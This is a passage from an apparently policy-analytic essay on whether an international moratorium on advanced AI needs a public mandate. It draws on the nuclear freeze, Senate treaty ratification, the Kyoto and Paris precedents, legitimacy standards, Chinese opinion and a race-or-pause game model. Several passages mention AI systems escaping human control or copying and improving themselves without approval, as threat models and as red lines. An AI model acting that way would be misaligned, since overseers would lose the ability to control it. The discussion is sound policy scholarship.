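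The United States never adopted the freeze. It kept building weapons, and in late 1983 it began placing new missiles in Western Europe. But in December 1987, in a change few people had expected, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons.

Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiations and milder language. Reagan's former national security adviser Robert McFarlane told Wittner that officials had seen the freeze as a serious threat to their weapons programme in Congress and to Reagan's re-election in 1984. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), emphasizes Reagan's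 own long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, when the movement was already shrinking.

The timing suggests the movement had some early influence. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, the month of the New York demonstration, after more than a year in office without them. The 1987 treaty is harder to credit to the movement, because it depended on Soviet concessions that American marchers could not have produced. The freeze campaign may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate by the time Gorbachev was ready.

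### From pressure to a vote

On this evidence, mobilization does not create a mandate, and its role depends on the law. Where citizens can force a vote by collecting signatures, mobilizing people is a formal step toward a mandate. Supporters of the freeze took that step where they could, and residents took it for many of the local measures on data centres in 2026. In US national politics, a movement can only apply pressure until a party adopts its demand and makes it a main election issue.

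Premise 4 is therefore true only if "producing" a mandate means bringing about a vote that might confer one. Pressure can also get a law passed without such a vote, which may satisfy campaigners who hold the practical version of the argument. Those who hold the moral version have to ask for a vote they could lose, and accept the result if they do. The nuclear freeze campaign put its proposal to voters in ten states and lost in Arizona.

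## Treaties, changes of government and the consent of other countries

The practical version of the argument, that a halt will not last without a public mandate, ought to be strongest for a treaty. A treaty moratorium might have to last for decades, and it would collapse if a new government in Washington or Beijing pulled out. The moral version is harder to apply to treaties, because they affect people in other countries who had no vote.

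### Negotiating at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compares diplomacy to a game that each leader plays at two tables. The leader negotiates with foreign leaders at one table, and at the other with the domestic legislators, officials and interest groups whose support the leader needs. An international deal counts only if the people at the domestic table ratify it, either in a formal vote or by cooperating with it. Putnam calls the set of deals that would be ratified at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

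In an invented example, the United States and China disagree only about how many inspections of data centres to allow each year. The US Senate would accept no fewer than 20 and China's leaders no more than 30, so any number from 20 to 30 could pass in both countries. If the Senate insisted on at least 25, the remaining range would favour the Americans, but if it insisted on at least 35, there would be no deal. A small win-set, meaning the range of deals that could pass at home, is therefore a bargaining advantage unless it is too small to overlap with the other country's. President Carter used this advantage in the Panama Canal negotiations by warning Panama's leader that further American concessions would endanger the treaty in the Senate. The risk was real, since the Senate approved the canal treaties in 1978 with one vote to spare.

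Putnam also distinguishes cheating, where a government breaks a promise because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, where it can't keep the promise because its own legislature refuses. Inspectors can catch cheating but can't prevent involuntary defection. China might trust an American president and still doubt that the Senate would approve a treaty or that the next president would keep it.

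A mass movement could enlarge or shrink the American win-set, the range of treaties the Senate would ratify. Senators voting on a treaty choose between it and no treaty, so they will accept more if they think having none would be disastrous. Campaigners who convinced them of this would give the negotiators more room. But publicity also brings in people who don't mind if the talks fail. Putnam thinks this happened over the Panama Canal, where public attention seems to have made both sides less flexible. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson toured the country to win support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it.

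Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but preferred safety standards to a ban. Opponents of a treaty could therefore promise a domestic safety law, so that voting against the treaty wouldn't seem like doing nothing.

### Thirty-four senators

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and have about 7% of the country's people. Those senators would not all vote the same way, but even a large national majority would not guarantee ratification. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need votes from both.

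*The ratification premium* argues that dovish presidents can win support for peace with a rival by making deals with other elites, contrary to the old belief that only a president with a hawkish reputation can do so, as Richard Nixon did with China. Barack Obama, for example, promised large sums for nuclear weapons facilities before the Senate approved the New START arms treaty in 2010. A president friendly to AI companies might therefore get a moratorium through the Senate with fewer concessions to sceptical senators than a president from Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party.

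#### Kyoto

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement at Kyoto that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required rich countries to cut emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. In December negotiators agreed on a protocol that bound only the rich countries. President Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 (Carbon Brief, *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*), but he never sent it to the Senate. President Bush rejected it in March 2001. The United States had never ratified the protocol, so his decision was not a withdrawal, although people often call it one.

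In Putnam's terms, the negotiators chose a deal they knew was outside the American win-set. More public support might eventually have changed some senators' minds. Polls around 2001 found that more Americans favoured the protocol than opposed it, but few of them based their vote on it. An AI treaty that bound the United States more tightly than China would probably meet the same objection.

#### Paris

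Diplomats avoided a Senate vote the next time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018), presidents can make many international commitments by executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress usually authorizes these agreements by ordinary law, often years in advance, and presidents make a few on their own authority. During the Paris climate talks in December 2015, American officials noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts in emissions. They had the word changed to "should" because a binding target might have required the Senate's consent. Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote.

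Because one president had joined the Paris Agreement alone, a later president could withdraw without anyone else's consent. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, and under the agreement's rules the exit took effect on 4 November 2020. President Biden brought the country back in on 19 February 2021. Trump began a second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. No other country has left the agreement even once (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*).

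Even if Obama had asked for a proper treaty, which 34 senators could have blocked, a later president might still have been able to leave it. In 2026 Trump also began withdrawing from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty that the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992, according to Scientific American. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) dates his notice to 27 February 2026 and the exit to a year later. Just Security reports that most lawyers think a president may constitutionally leave a Senate-approved treaty this way, though Lawfare describes the question as unresolved.

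Congress can try to make leaving a treaty harder. In 2023 it passed a law forbidding any president to withdraw from NATO without either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. Supporters of an AI treaty could ask for the same protection, but no court has ruled on whether such a law is constitutional.

### Surviving changes of government

A small difference in the risk of reversal at each election becomes a large one over time. In another invented example, one measure has a 40% chance of reversal at each change of government and a second has a 10% chance. If the risk is the same each time, the first measure has a probability of 0.6³, or about 0.22, of surviving three changes, compared with 0.9³, or about 0.73, for the second.

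The White House has changed parties five times since 2000, about once every five years. At that rate, a 30-year treaty would go through six changes, and the two probabilities would fall to about 5% and 53%. In practice, the risk varies from one change to the next. The United States stayed in the climate convention through five changes of party in the White House and left after the sixth.

The figures in the example are made up, and there is little evidence that a public mandate can turn the first kind of measure into the second. If it could, that would be an excellent practical reason to seek one.

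#### Legal form

Researchers know more about whether legal form makes agreements last, although they disagree about that too. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko studied 7,966 American agreements reported in force between 1982 and 2012. He estimates that a typical agreement had a 15% chance of going out of force during that period if made as a treaty, and a 50% chance if made as an executive agreement. The gap remained after he accounted for the subject, the president and the partner country. His explanation is that a president who works to find 67 Senate votes shows other countries that he is serious.

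Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko counts an agreement as a failure even if it ends on its planned end date. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four limited-term agreements to supply farm products to Taiwan, and cooperation continued throughout. In Koremenos's own sample, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a planned end date. If that explains most of the gap Nyarko found between the two, Senate approval may add little durability.

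Her criticism also suggests a better design for an AI treaty. She argues that when governments can't predict how an agreement will work out, a promise for a fixed period is more credible than a permanent one, because each government knows it can renegotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI treaty could also start with a fixed term, as long as its members planned how to lift the limits gradually at the end.

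The United States may offer other governments only a nonbinding agreement, rather than a treaty or an executive agreement. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway write in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2022) that the Senate treaty process "has been dying a slow death for decades" and that nonbinding agreements are increasingly overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements. Of the three forms, a nonbinding pause would be the easiest to announce, but also to abandon.

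#### Public support

Public support did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. In a Washington Post and ABC News poll in June 2017, 59% of Americans opposed Trump's decision to leave and 28% supported it. But most of his own voters backed the decision, and few of the others had chosen a candidate because of the climate. This fits the finding of Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) that federal programmes were in more danger when the party balance in Congress had changed since their creation. Support from both parties may therefore matter more than the size of the national majority. AI policy has an advantage here, since the Sanders and Casar proposal had majority support among voters of both parties in the Data for Progress poll.

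Even an explicit mandate can be short-lived. In November 2016, 51.6% of South Dakota's voters approved a law on lobbying and campaign money, and the state legislature repealed it less than three months later. Legislators would probably have hesitated longer if the law had won 80% of the vote.

The survival of Obama's health care law seems to be better evidence that public support helps laws last, though nobody can say how much general public opinion contributed. When Republicans tried to repeal the law in 2017, it was more popular than when Congress passed it, and the Senate rejected the last repeal bill 51 to 49. But millions of people would also have lost their insurance, and hospitals and doctors lobbied against repeal. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when they change which groups have power and give people a reason to plan around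 them.

A moratorium on AI would have trouble building such support. People on Obama's health plan knew they benefited from it, but nobody would know that the moratorium had saved their life. Companies that wanted it gone would know exactly what it cost them. Its supporters could create some beneficiaries, such as a safety industry that depended on inspection contracts, but that industry would have an interest in keeping the moratorium after the danger had passed.

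The practical argument therefore rests on a plausible guess. A mandate from many voters in both parties would probably make reversal somewhat less likely, but nothing in this record justifies lowering an estimate of that risk from 40% to 10%.

### Do people accept a decision because of how it was made?

A mandate might also make the losing side more willing to accept the result. Psychologists have long held that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the procedure was fair. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues tested this in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), with experiments that varied both how a decision was made and whether participants got the outcome they wanted. Fair procedures increased acceptance a little, but getting the preferred outcome increased it far more.

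Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues (2019) asked Norwegians to judge imaginary referendums on joining the European Union. They were more willing to see a result as legitimate if turnout was high and the majority large, but also if their own side had won. This suggests that a narrow vote to halt AI on a low turnout would do little to win over the people who opposed a halt.

An experiment by the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) is more encouraging and closer to the problem of an AI race. Participants played a game in which each did better by cheating, but all did better if everyone cooperated. They then voted on whether to add a fine for cheating. A computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or impose a rule, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and played under the same rule. The fine produced more cooperation when the players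 had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

So a vote can change behaviour even when the same rule would have applied without it. But these players were students with small sums at stake, and they had all taken part in the decision. A company that expected to lose billions might behave differently, and so might a foreign government that had no vote.

### People who never voted for the treaty

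International law bases authority on state consent. A treaty binds the countries that join it and creates no duties for the others. This protects small countries from laws made by large ones. It also lets whoever controls a government consent for everyone in the country, including people the government imprisons for disagreeing.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane criticize this standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They point out that many governments do not represent their people, and that weak states often have little choice about joining. Democracy on a world scale would be a better source of authority, but it does not exist and nobody knows how to create it soon. They therefore propose a standard in between. A global institution has the right to make rules if:

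- democratic states continue to consent to it;
- it does not commit serious violations of basic human rights;
- it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, compared with alternatives that are actually available;
- it does roughly what it claims to do, and follows its own procedures;
- it gives outsiders enough reliable information to judge it, contest its goals and demand changes.

A treaty led by the United States and China, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, could meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Its council could protect human rights by limiting searches and interviews of researchers. The first condition is harder, because consent means little if a democracy must expect sanctions or sabotage for leaving. Other democracies could have seats on the council and a vote on renewing the treaty, which would slow the treaty down but give their consent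 some meaning.

The last condition conflicts with the treaty's purpose. Inspectors could not publish everything they found, since some of it might help people build the systems the treaty bans. They could still publish how many sites they had visited, what kinds of violation they had found and why they thought the limits were still necessary. They could also let independent scientists from countries outside the council check the full records. Without these measures, people in Kenya or Brazil would have to trust two governments they did not elect.

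Savage and Weale (2009), in *Political representation and the normative logic of two-level games*, consider the moral side of Putnam's model. A negotiator has to be both accountable to the public at home and fair to other states. A strong domestic mandate can make it harder to be fair. If voters have approved a precise text, their negotiator has little freedom to accept another state's reasonable request. Voters could avoid this by authorizing a clearly described kind of treaty, with limits on what the negotiator may give away, and leaving the details to the talks.

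### What a mandate could mean in China

China has no competitive national elections, so it cannot give the kind of public mandate that premise 2 requires. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies important treaties, does not defy the leaders of the Communist Party. If a treaty needed an explicit mandate from every public it bound, no treaty with China would be legitimate, including those that limit nuclear and biological weapons, and few people would accept that conclusion.

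But the Chinese government still has to negotiate at home. Putnam stresses that ratification need not be democratic, and gives the example of the Japanese military's special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. Chinese leaders would need the cooperation of ministries, the army, local governments and technology companies. They also pay some attention to public anger. In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the harsh Covid-19 controls, and in early December the government abandoned most of them. The economic cost and the spread of the virus also help explain that change. Even when protesters can force the government to retreat, they have no regular way to approve a policy.

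Chinese opinion about AI looks much more favourable than American opinion. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's online panel in China is more urban and better educated than the population, and some respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster. The question was also about everyday products, and someone could like a translation app and still fear superintelligence.

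Evidence on a pause is weaker. In 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research group, surveyed several hundred people about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Just over a quarter supported the pause, but about nine in ten wanted a framework of ethics and safety rules for large models. The survey is now old and its sample was not representative, but the results resemble the American pattern of broad support for rules and much less for a halt.

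Some prominent Chinese scientists share the fear of losing control of AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, met Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio in Beijing. They jointly proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Scientists like Yao cannot speak for the Chinese public, but their support may be more useful to a negotiator than the public's. Putnam found that the economic bargain at the 1978 Bonn summit was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what other countries were demanding. The German chancellor, for instance, pretended to be reluctant while letting other countries push him into a policy he privately favoured.

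### States that refuse

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that few countries would refuse a ban once they understood the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, it argues that no leader would race toward a technology that would kill everyone, including the leader's own children. It adds that military force might be needed to stop a country that went ahead anyway, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

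Milder measures may be enough for a long time. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence agencies. Miotti notes that one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to make them. A country outside the treaty would struggle to replace either. But he expects chips and algorithms to improve, which would shrink this advantage within years.

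A refusing country could fairly object that it never agreed to the rules. One answer, implied by the reversal argument, is that a government may defend its people against a grave danger without the consent of whoever is creating it. If the danger is large and close enough, that would justify stopping a dangerous project, but not every rule in the treaty. If a coalition bombed a data centre because its members put the risk at 95% when the true risk was close to zero, it would have killed people for nothing. A country that doubts the danger has the same reason as Mattila to demand proof before anyone uses force.

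The United Nations Security Council offers a more legitimate route. It can bind all UN member countries, and in 2004 it required them to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the Council has only 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a resolution. This route would be available only if the United States and China already agreed, and it could never be used against either of them.

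The history of nuclear weapons is only partly encouraging for an AI treaty. Far fewer countries have them than many people feared in the 1960s, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The world has lived with those four exceptions, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty would have to keep every country from building one.

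### Could self-interest do the work of a mandate?

If pausing were in each country's own interest, a treaty would depend much less on public support. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that pausing could be in each country's interest, contrary to the usual view that each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses. Racing gives a state a better chance of building superintelligence first, but carries a 15% risk of losing control of it. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a loss of control lowers both states' payoffs by *C*.

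For two evenly matched states, with *s* as the chance that a racing winner stays in control and *B* as a measure of how much racing helps, the model has two thresholds:

- If the rival pauses, a state should pause when *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e⁻ᴮ) / 2(1 − *s*) − 1.
- If the rival races, it should pause only when *C* ≥ *sW*(eᴮ − 1) / 2(1 − *s*) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 0.85. In their case of "informed enemies", the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *B* is 1.5, which puts the thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9. If both governments think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise races. Roussel and colleagues call this middle range "Trust", and a treaty with inspections would be most useful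 there.

The outcome is different if one country has a large enough lead that it would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. The follower, which today would be China, is therefore harder to persuade to pause.

The model supports going slowly better than it supports a long ban. Its numbers seem to favor a moratorium strongly, since most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good. But in the model, a state that pauses removes the whole 15% risk and can still win. Real governments could not be sure that any delay would make superintelligence safe, and the MIRI draft would bar both countries from building it for perhaps decades. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed,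 and one co-author is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute organized the Statement on Superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge another simplification that matters more for a mandate. They treat each country as one player, although a president facing an election in a year may choose what helps now over what protects the country later. Each government's choice also depends on how bad and how likely it believes the catastrophe to be. A new president who thinks the danger is science fiction would leave a treaty that a frightened predecessor had signed out of rational self-interest. Self-interest could lead countries to join a moratorium without a public mandate, but it could keep them in it only if successive leaders held similar beliefs. A public that shared those beliefs would make it harder to elect a leader who did not.

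The American and Chinese governments have so far discussed much smaller steps. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met President Trump in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The September announcements set no limit on what either country may train. The incident channel could still help with trust, because each government would learn whether the other had also seen systems escape control.
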